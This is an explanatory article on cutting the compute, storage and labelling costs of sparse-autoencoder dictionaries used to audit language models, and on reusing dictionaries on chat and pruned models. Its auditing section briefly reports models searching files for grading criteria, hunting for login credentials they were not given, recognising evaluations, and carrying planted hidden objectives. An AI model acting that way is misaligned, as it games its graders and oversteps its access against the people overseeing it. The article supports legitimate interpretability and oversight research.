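# Techniques that lower the cost of dictionary learning on language model activations

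## What a dictionary of activations is and what an auditor does with it

Dictionary learning writes each vector in a large collection as a sum of a few entries from one shared list, the dictionary. Vision researchers used it on images in the 1990s. Since 2023, researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have applied it to the vectors that language models compute as they process text. A good dictionary breaks each of these vectors into parts that a person can name, such as Arabic text, a citation in a scientific paper, or an attempt to get around a security control. Auditors, who examine models for hidden or unwanted behaviour, use those parts to decide what to investigate.

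Each dictionary fits only one place in one model, so an auditor who wants to cover every layer of every new version has to train many of them. Training them all is hardest for teams outside the largest laboratories who audit open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately. Both blocks read from each token's running vector, called the residual stream, and add their output to it. The residual stream after layer 12 is the token's starting vector plus everything the first twelve layers added.

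An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one point in the network. Researchers often take it from the residual stream, but they can also use the input or output of an MLP block. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, a residual-stream activation has 512 numbers. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) examines open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose residual-stream activations have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers.

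Most of those numbers stand for more than one thing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron (one unit of the network, and so one coordinate of an activation) that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An auditor who sees this neuron fire has four unrelated explanations to choose from.

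The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any concept or property that the model represents. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so any further features have to overlap with these. For example, suppose three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each stands for a feature. If only one feature is present, projecting the activation onto either of the other arrows gives −0.5, which a network can cut off to zero. If two features are present together, projecting onto either of their arrows gives 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes little interference as long as features rarely occur together. This seems to be the case in text, since any one sentence touches very few of the subjects a model has to handle.

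Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reasoned that if every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, an algorithm that looks for sparse sums might recover the set.

### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and rebuilds an activation

The algorithm they used is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network with one hidden layer. In its basic form it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

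$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has m rows and d columns, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a vector of m offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z holds m numbers, one for each dictionary entry, or latent, and $z_j$ is how strongly latent j fires on this token. The dictionary's width, m, is normally larger than d. Wu and Che, for example, used 65,536 latents for activations of about 4,000 numbers. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has d rows and m columns, and its column j is the direction of latent j, the vector that this latent contributes to the sum. The reconstruction is $\hat{x}$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset of d numbers.

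Nothing in these two equations makes z sparse. With more latents than dimensions, the network could copy x by firing thousands of latents at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the original. The original loss function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, therefore has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its reconstruction. The L1 norm $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in z, which here equals the sum of the firing strengths. The researcher chooses the weight λ, and a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Researchers also hold every decoder column at a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every firing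 strength and doubling the length of every column.

An example small enough to work by hand has d = 3 and m = 4. Both offsets are zero, and the encoder's rows are the same vectors as the decoder's columns, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues. The activation is x = (2, 1, 1).

| Latent | Direction | Direction · x | Firing strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
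| 3 | (0, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −2 | 0 |

Two latents fire, with strengths 2 and 1.4, so the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0.84, 1.12). It misses x by (0, 0.16, −0.12), so the squared error is 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04. The firing strengths sum to 3.4, so with λ = 0.1 the total loss is 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.4 = 0.38.

In the same example, lowering latent 1 from 2 to 1.95 raises the squared error by 0.0025 but reduces the L1 penalty by 0.005, so the total loss falls even though the reconstruction is worse. Shu and colleagues call this bias shrinkage. It is one reason many later SAEs drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents directly, with rules such as TopK and BatchTopK.

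### Measuring the reconstruction

L0, the average number of latents active per token, and the number of dead latents show how much of a dictionary is in use. In the single-token example above, L0 is 2. A dead latent never or almost never fires, so it takes up memory and computing time while detecting little or nothing.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. Its complement is the fraction of variance unexplained, the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar{x}$:

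$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

To measure added loss, the researcher replaces x with $\hat{x}$ inside the language model, runs the remaining layers, and records how much the model's next-token prediction error rises. Some papers rescale added loss as "loss recovered", where 1 means no added loss and 0 means that the reconstruction does as badly as a vector of zeros.

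A dictionary that explains more of the variance does not always add less to the loss. Wu and Che trained a single dictionary jointly on four models. It explained 69% of the variance on Llama-3.1-8B and added 0.10 to the loss, while on Gemma-2-9B it explained only 59% but added just 0.02. Some of the variance in an activation evidently matters little to the rest of the model, and the amount may differ between models.

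### Measuring single latents

An auditor reads latents one at a time, and good reconstruction does not guarantee that any of them is informative. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE of unlimited width could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1, yet explain nothing. Their benchmark adds tests of individual latents and small groups of latents, and they ran it on more than 200 SAEs.

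Sparse probing starts with a concept that has known labels, such as whether a review is positive. It picks the 1, 2 or 5 latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on only those latents. If the classifier is highly accurate with one latent, that latent roughly corresponds to the concept. SAEBench uses 35 such tasks, drawn from biographies, product reviews, parliamentary proceedings, computer code and news.

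Sparsity pressure encourages a failure called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a "mammal" latent and a "pig" latent would both fire on the word "pig". Training can make the activations sparser by turning the "mammal" latent into "mammal, except pigs" and having the "pig" latent carry both meanings. The benchmark measures absorption with spelling. A latent for words that begin with S may fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, and the absorption score is the share of the "starts with S" signal that other latents carry in its place. An auditor could easily miss this error, because the latent looks right on every example they are likely to check.

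The automated interpretability score measures how well a written explanation of a latent predicts where the latent fires. One language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes the explanation. A model then uses the explanation to pick out, from a shuffled set of fourteen passages, those on which the latent is active. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights, which had learned nothing, and these scored only slightly below SAEs from the trained model. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe the latent's firing in words, but not that the model uses the concept.

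The last two tests are causal because they switch latents off and measure a specific effect. Spurious correlation removal starts with biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. A classifier trained on these biographies to tell the professions apart also learns to use gender. The test sets the latents most tied to gender to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set. A score of 1 means the classifier now does as well as one trained directly on profession, and 0 means no improvement. Targeted probe perturbation uses several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists, with one classifier for each. It sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero, and the score is the accuracy lost on that class minus the average accuracy lost on the others.

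Good reconstruction does not guarantee good individual latents. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct well from several nested parts of the dictionary, were slightly worse on reconstruction but led by 30 to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly reports that SAEs trained to preserve the model's final output matched ordinary ones on prediction error but did notably worse on absorption and on both causal tests.

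The causal half of that evidence is now much weaker. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. The targeted probe perturbation score with 50 latents removed varied by 23% of its average. With 500 removed, both causal scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs. A larger version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets, varied by only 0.2% and was the most reliable test in the audit, though even it separated variants of the same design poorly. So when someone reports that a dictionary trained with less compute scores as well as one trained with more, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on which score they used, and a small gap from a single run is very weak evidence either way.

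### What an auditor does with the latents

Auditing a model means investigating whether it has aims or habits that its developers did not intend. Auditors examine a model's activations because its text can leave things out. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* are a newer tool that turns activations into written descriptions. On 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, these descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised it was being evaluated. Anthropic found such signs even in evaluation transcripts where the model almost never mentioned being evaluated.

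An auditor with a dictionary typically runs the model on test prompts, encodes the activations, and lists the latents that fire. Most are expected. The interesting ones are those the task doesn't explain, such as a latent for concealment on a routine coding task. A latent's label is only a guess from the passages that activate it, so Wu and Che treat labels as hypotheses and test them on fresh examples and altered prompts, and then by intervention. To ablate latent j, the auditor subtracts its contribution, $z_j$ times its direction, from the activation and continues running the model. To steer, the auditor adds a multiple of the direction. If the label is right, the behaviour should change as predicted and unrelated behaviour should stay the same. For example, when Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes, the prediction that dropped most was the letter "s".

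Anthropic described a much larger version in April 2026, in the system card (the published report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers chose SAE latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour, and sampled transcripts periodically during training. They flagged any transcript in which a latent's peak firing reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, the team discarded clusters where the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the worst of the rest. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria for its work.

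The interventions in that investigation also show why labels need testing. In one transcript, a latent for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Damping the latent reduced the searching. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model began to flag the task as unsafe and refuse, so the latent did not simply make the model take risks.

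Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are the right tool for any of this. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review large comparisons in which SAEs do worse than simple baselines at detecting a given concept or steering towards it. These results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to cut back its SAE research. Part of the reason is that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier on the raw activation starts with an advantage. But someone has to name the concept before that classifier can be built. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful where nobody can name the concept yet, and they count auditing among those cases. The argument seems right for the part of an audit that looks for surprises. Anthropic's monitoring mostly began from a list of known concerns, and for those the cheaper classifier is at least worth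 considering for a team on a small budget.

### Why a rare latent can decide an audit

An audit-relevant feature is one whose firing would help an auditor notice or explain a hidden or unwanted behaviour. Which features qualify depends on the model and the question. Some are common; a latent for risky code may fire often in a programming assistant. Others are very rare. One of the hidden objectives that Wu and Che planted in their test models was to promote a fictional dessert brand, and a feature for that objective would almost never fire on ordinary web text.

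Missing such a rare feature barely changes average scores. Suppose it occurs on one token in a million, and a dictionary without a latent for it loses a fifth of the variance on that token. Explained variance then falls by 0.0000002. Even if the model's prediction error on that token rose by 5, a very large increase for one prediction, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005. Wu and Che measured added losses of 0.02 to 0.15 on the models their dictionaries were trained on. Reconstruction scores would not reveal the missing latent, and neither would a sparse-probing suite about professions and product reviews.

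Training minimises the same kind of average, so rare features are also the most likely to be missed when someone cuts compute. Chanin's synthetic test data have 16,384 known features, some far more frequent than others, and his SAEs have 4,096 latents. He assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and misses the other 12,288. Shorter training has a similar risk, since a feature that occurs once per million tokens appears only about 50 times in 50 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their scores made most of their gains in the first 50 million tokens of a 500-million-token run, but they warn that small numerical gains after that point may hide large qualitative ones.

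Rarely firing latents are also harder to check. SAEBench computes its automated interpretability score from a sample of 2 million tokens and skips dead latents. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens would most likely not fire in that sample, so it would look the same as a dead one.

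## What a training run costs and where the cost falls

Finding rare features takes wide dictionaries and a lot of text, and both add computing time. In some jobs nearly all of that time goes into training the dictionaries, and in others most of it goes into running the language model. A technique that speeds up one of these steps may hardly reduce the total if the other step takes longer.

### Adding up the compute

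The language model has to read text and produce activations before a dictionary can learn to rebuild them. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, call the compute for producing the activations A and the compute for training one dictionary T. One pass over the text produces activations at every layer, so a team that trains a dictionary for each of L layers pays for A only once:

$$\text{total compute} = A + L \times T$$

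Their totals for Pythia-410M, a small research model with 24 layers, give a rough split between the two costs. Training 24 dictionaries on a billion tokens takes 4.73 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Training only nine, by letting similar layers share one, takes 2.21 × 10¹⁸. A is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the 15 extra dictionaries, at about 0.168 × 10¹⁸ operations each. All 24 dictionaries therefore take about 4.03 × 10¹⁸, which leaves 0.70 × 10¹⁸ for A, or 15% of the larger total.

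Many teams train several dictionaries per layer. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1 8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites per layer and two widths. Trying several sparsity levels multiplies that number. In the formula, L then stands for the number of dictionaries, and A stays the same as long as they all learn from the same pass over the text.

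### A worked example: Llama-3.1 8B

An activation in Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. A dictionary with 131,072 latents needs an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix of 4,096 × 131,072 numbers each, or about 1.07 billion parameters in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. That comes to about 6.4 billion operations, or 6.4 GFLOP, per token. (Six is slightly too high, because the encoder has no earlier layer to pass its error back to. The *Group-SAE* totals imply about five.)

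The language model is much larger, with about 7 billion parameters in its 32 layers, but its weights stay fixed, so it needs only a forward pass. That takes two operations per parameter, or about 14 GFLOP per token. Training a single wide dictionary therefore takes almost half as much compute per token as running the entire model.

Training one such dictionary per layer takes 32 × 6.4 ≈ 206 GFLOP per token. Computing the activations adds 14 GFLOP, for a total of 220 GFLOP per token, or 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations for a billion tokens. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 150 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $460.

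Now suppose the team wants only one dictionary, with 16,384 latents, at layer 16. The forward pass can stop halfway through the model, so computing the activations takes 7 GFLOP per token. Training the dictionary takes 0.8. The table lists the compute for these two jobs and three others, in GFLOP per token.

| Job on Llama-3.1 8B | Generating activations | Training dictionaries | Training's share |
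|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, width 16,384 | 7 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Layer 16, width 131,072 | 7 | 6.4 | 48% |
| All 32 layers, width 16,384 | 14 | 26 | 65% |
| All 32 layers, width 131,072 | 14 | 206 | 94% |
| All 32 layers, four sites, widths 32,768 and 131,072 | 14 | 1,031 | 99% |

Doubling the speed of dictionary training would save only 5% of the compute for the job in the first row, but 47% in the fourth. Eliminating the compute needed to obtain activations would save just 6% in the fourth row. Training on fewer tokens is the only technique that saves the same fraction in every row, because A and T are both proportional to the number of tokens, but it is also the most likely to lose rare features.

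### Paying for activations once

The formula assumes that the team generates each activation only once. A team that tries one setting after another can easily break this assumption by regenerating the activations each time. Training ten dictionaries of width 16,384 at layer 16 takes about 15 GFLOP per token if they share activations, but 78 GFLOP if the team reruns the language model for each one.

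Sharing means either training all ten at once or saving the activations to disk. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expect regenerating to be better when disk space is limited, the disks are slow, or the team already knows exactly which settings it wants. A small team can easily run out of space, since a billion tokens of activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B take up 262 terabytes at two bytes per number.

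### What the large published suites used

In 2024 OpenAI trained one of the largest single dictionaries on record, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4. The dictionary still left out much of what GPT-4 uses. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

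Gao and colleagues also measured how training compute grows with dictionary width. On GPT-4, the number of tokens a dictionary needed before it stopped improving rose roughly as the width to the power 0.65. Compute per token rises in proportion to width, so total training compute rises as the width to the power 1.65. Doubling the width therefore takes about 3.1 times as much compute, and going from 16,384 latents to 131,072 takes about 31 times as much. The trend cannot continue forever, because at some width each latent would get almost no examples to learn from.

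Dead latents can waste much of this money. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains the dead latents. A 34-million-latent dictionary that Anthropic trained in the same year ended with only 12 million live latents.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, contains more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, or more than 2,000 if each sparsity level counts separately. Each dictionary was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues report that the suite took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and that the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the suite used at least 6 × 10²², nearly 300 times as many as the Llama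 example.

In that project, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations for a 131,072-latent dictionary in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and the team used three sites in each, so training one dictionary of this width per site, at a single sparsity level, would take the eight chips about four months.

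The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion dictionary parameters. The team still had to limit which dictionaries it trained. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), every layer got dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, but only four layers per model got the full range of widths, up to a million. Dictionaries that span several layers were even harder to train, because their compute grows with the square of the number of layers unless sparse kernels, programs that skip inactive latents, reduce it.

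The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), one of two smaller suites from that year, covers every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters each. Its listed layer counts imply 544 dictionaries with about 250 billion parameters in total. The team limited the number of dictionaries by using only the residual stream and two sparsity levels.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, which is closer to what a well-funded academic group might have. The team trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens per model and covered every layer and three sites of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-8B, they had finished only the residual stream at the first nine of 36 layers when they published in June 2026. An auditor could miss a lot with the 8B suite, because it has no dictionaries yet for the later layers. In the two smaller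 models, the latents that the team used to steer towards refusing requests were both past the halfway point of the network.

### Labelling the latents

A newly trained dictionary has no labels, and teams usually pay for a language model to write them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates a cost of $200 per million latents when Llama 3.1 70B is given 40 examples of each. That estimate looks low, because 40 examples of 32 tokens each come to 1.28 billion tokens for a million latents, which would cost about $440 at the per-token price implied by the paper's other estimates.

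Checking the labels costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues compared several ways to do it, using 100 passages per latent:

| Scoring method | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Measures how similar the label and the passage are | $50 |
| Detection | Decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires | $676 |
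| Simulation | Predicts the firing strength on every token | $3,600 |

The last three prices are for scoring with Llama 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about nine times as much. Fuzzing was not the most expensive method, but its scores agreed most closely with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.32 for embedding.

The Llama example produces 32 × 131,072 latents, or about 4.2 million. Scoring them all by fuzzing at the 2024 price would cost about $28,000, which a team that counts only GPU hours could overlook. That is roughly 60 times the assumed cost of training, and it is still well above the roughly $3,700 that compute would cost with 8 billion training tokens.

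Labelling the latents also takes time. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025, but Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* page, where anyone can look them up, listed January 26, 2026 as the expected date for having all the labels.

Full scoring may not be worth the money. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents from GPT-2 small. The software had cut most passages so that the latent fired most strongly on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked got 98% right, averaged over passages with and without the latent. The language models that read the labels got 84%. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule that used only the number of marks, which depends less on that reconstruction, got 97%. The language models may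 not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it was wrong. Still, a high score on such passages is poor evidence that a label is right. Cutting the passages at random points removes the middle-token clue and should add little to the cost.

Rare latents are again the hardest to deal with. Paulo and colleagues collected their examples from 10 million tokens. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% never fired in that sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. This was partly because the passages were short. With passages as long as those in training, only 5% never fired. Labelling therefore requires enough text to find examples of the latents an auditor may care about most.

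Teams can save money by labelling fewer latents. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on a model that predicts protein structures. Judging only latents that reappeared in independently trained dictionaries cut the cost of each interpretable latent found from $1.69 to $0.33. But the filter requires training those extra dictionaries, and it found fewer interpretable latents in total. This is a drawback for an audit, since a rare latent may well appear in one training run and not in the next.

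Waiting to label the latents seems safer. An auditor can run the test prompts first and label only those that fire unexpectedly. Scoring 5,000 of them by fuzzing would cost about $34 at the 2024 price.

### Which technique reduces which cost

| Cost | When it matters most | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating activations (A) | A few narrow dictionaries | Storing activations and using them more than once |
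| Training one dictionary (T) | Wide dictionaries | Sparse kernels; starting from an existing dictionary |
| Number of layers | Dictionaries at every layer | Choosing a few layers; letting similar layers share a dictionary |
| Number of widths | Comparing dictionary sizes | Matryoshka training, which fits several sizes in one run |
| Number of sparsity levels | Searching for a suitable L0 | TopK and BatchTopK, which set L0 directly |
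| Storage | Many layers and many tokens | Streaming activations; storing each number in fewer bytes |
| Repeating the work for each model version | Frequent updates | Reusing or fine-tuning the old dictionary |
| Labelling | Millions of latents | Labelling only the latents that an audit turns up |

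## Using an existing dictionary on a changed model

Reusing a dictionary that someone else has trained takes the least compute. Many published dictionaries, including most of Gemma Scope, come from base models, which have only learned to predict text. Auditors more often need to examine a chat model, which is a base model trained further on conversations, or a version fine-tuned for a narrower purpose or pruned to run with less compute.

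If the old dictionary still works on the changed model, the team doesn't need to train a new one. Checking this takes about 100,000 tokens. With Llama-3.1 8B, the team would run that text through the old and new models, each with and without the dictionary inserted. These four runs would take the GPU from the earlier example about 15 seconds, compared with about nine hours to train a single dictionary with 131,072 latents at layer 16 on a billion tokens.

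### Checking the fit

1. Take activations from the same place in the network. Software packages count layers differently, and the residual stream "before layer 16" is the same vector as the one "after layer 15".
2. Apply the same scaling. Training programs often divide activations by a constant so that their average size is standard, and the dictionary expects activations of that size. Gemma Scope's published weights already include the constant. Its makers also tried rescaling a chat model's activations to match the base model's average size, and found no benefit.
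3. Set aside outlier tokens, whose activations are many times longer than the rest. Most of them are the marker that opens a text, or a newline near the start.
4. Compare L0, explained variance and added loss on the old and the new model, using both general text and replies written by the new model. Added loss on users' prompts is hard to interpret, because chat models are not trained to predict what users write.

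A large rise in L0 is a useful warning that the encoder is using many more latents to describe unfamiliar activations. This check does not work for TopK dictionaries, because they always use k latents.

### From base models to chat models

Researchers tried this in 2024 on three pairs of models. For Mistral-7B, they trained one dictionary of about 131,000 latents on the base model and another on the chat model, both halfway up the residual stream, and applied each to both models. These are the results without outlier tokens:

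| Dictionary | Model | L0 | Loss recovered | Added loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 98.71% | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 96.82% | 0.28 | 52.6% |

On the chat model, the base dictionary recovers almost as much of the loss as the chat model's own dictionary, but it explains 8 percentage points less of the variance. The two measures disagree partly because loss recovered is measured on a wide scale. Replacing the activations with zeros, which counts as 0% recovered, raised the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so the difference between loss increases of 0.08 and 0.10 barely changes the percentage.

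The rest probably arises because some of the variance has little effect on the model's predictions, as in Wu and Che's comparison of Llama and Gemma. The Gemma Scope team suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly old features fire, and adds some chat-specific features that matter little for next-token prediction. A dictionary without those new features would explain less variance but add hardly any loss. The test text makes this more likely, because it came from a general collection of web pages, books and code, where chat features are of little use. An auditor should therefore take the drop in explained variance seriously.

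The conflict between the two measures is even clearer in the smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The base dictionary explained less of the variance in the chat model's activations than the chat dictionary did (59% against 76%), but it also increased the loss by less (0.24 against 0.43).

On replies written by Mistral's chat model, the two dictionaries were closer, explaining 49.7% and 54.4% of the variance, but neither did well. The model predicts its own replies almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.16, and inserting either dictionary roughly tripled that loss. Both dictionaries were trained only on general text, so the chat dictionary was easy to match.

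The Gemma Scope team found the same pattern on 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Dictionaries trained on the base model added almost as little loss as dictionaries trained on the chat model, but the gap in explained variance was larger.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of switching to conversations from the effect of switching to a chat model. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Feeding conversations to the unchanged base models raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat models raised it by another 2–3%. So most of the loss of fit came from the kind of text, and a dictionary trained only on web pages would fit conversations less well even on its original model. Qwen2.5 models showed very little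 loss of fit, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in those models' original training data.

### Where transfer fails

Outlier tokens can badly distort average reconstruction scores. In Mistral's chat model, including the roughly 0.2% of tokens that are outliers cut the base dictionary's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2%, because squared error gives heavy weight to activations with very large norms. In the Qwen chat model, explained variance fell to −160%, far worse than predicting the average activation every time. An auditor can ignore these tokens when reading latents, but this is harder when inserting reconstructions into the model, because later tokens draw on the opening marker and the error spreads.

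The dictionary trained on the first version of Gemma 2B did not transfer to the chat model, even without the outliers. Its L0 was 39 on the base model and 219 on the chat model, where it added 6.99 to the loss. The researchers traced this to the weights, which had changed far more between the base and chat versions than is usual. Dictionaries for Gemma 2 transferred well, so a result for one generation of a model may not hold for the next.

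How well a dictionary transfers can also depend on the layer's depth. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*DLM-Scope*, 2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in a row of masked tokens over several steps. At five layers from layer 1 to layer 23, the base model's dictionaries added about as much loss to the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on that version. At layer 27, the deepest, the base model's dictionaries added more loss, and the gap was much larger on the model's own replies. Galichin and colleagues tested no layers deeper than about 75% of the way through a model, so their results do not rule out the same failure near the output of ordinary models.

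### Pruned models

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to save memory and computing time. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products, so it can keep small weights that have large inputs.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied Google DeepMind's published dictionaries, unchanged, to pruned models. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 1B. A perplexity of 64 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 64 tokens.

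| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Unexplained variance | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| 30% Wanda | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| 50% Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| 30% magnitude | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| 50% magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable after 50% Wanda pruning. That conclusion is hard to accept for this model, because it has practically stopped working, with a perplexity of 34,020. The dictionary still explains 97.6% of the variance in the model's activations, probably because a few very large components account for most of the variance and survive the pruning. The fact that only 11 latents explain 98.9% of the unpruned model's variance is consistent with this. A high explained-variance score is not enough to show that a dictionary suits a changed model.

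*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) provides better evidence, because the pruned model still worked. After 50% Wanda pruning, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 3.125, a perplexity of about 23. In the residual stream at layer 12, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance, compared with 88.3% for a dictionary trained on the pruned model. The original dictionary also added less loss (0.11 compared with 0.17).

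They also ran RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or a person while leaving other facts the same. In the residual stream, the original dictionary did better than the new one on all three attributes of Nobel prize winners and worse on all three attributes of cities, so the new dictionary had no clear advantage to justify training it.

In one result from Borobia and colleagues, rare latents survived pruning more often than frequent ones, which would be very useful to auditors. They trained new dictionaries before and after pruning, and counted a latent as surviving if the second dictionary had a closely matching direction. After 30% Wanda pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 85% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, but only 35% of the most frequent fifth.

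Shared starting weights may also explain the matches, which would be less encouraging. The before-and-after dictionaries seem to have started from the same weights, and a latent that rarely fires gets few updates in training, so it may match because it stayed close to where it started. Two dictionaries trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting weights shared fewer than 4% of their latents by a similar standard.

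### Models trained from different random seeds

A chat model or a pruned model gets its weights from the original model. Two models trained separately have no such connection, even if they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights.

In a May 2026 LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, independent researcher Jordan McCann claimed that this universality holds only "up to an unknown random rotation". The accompanying paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), applies a dictionary from one copy of Pythia-70M to eight others trained from different seeds. Average explained variance ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 depending on the layer, and was negative in the deeper half of the network.

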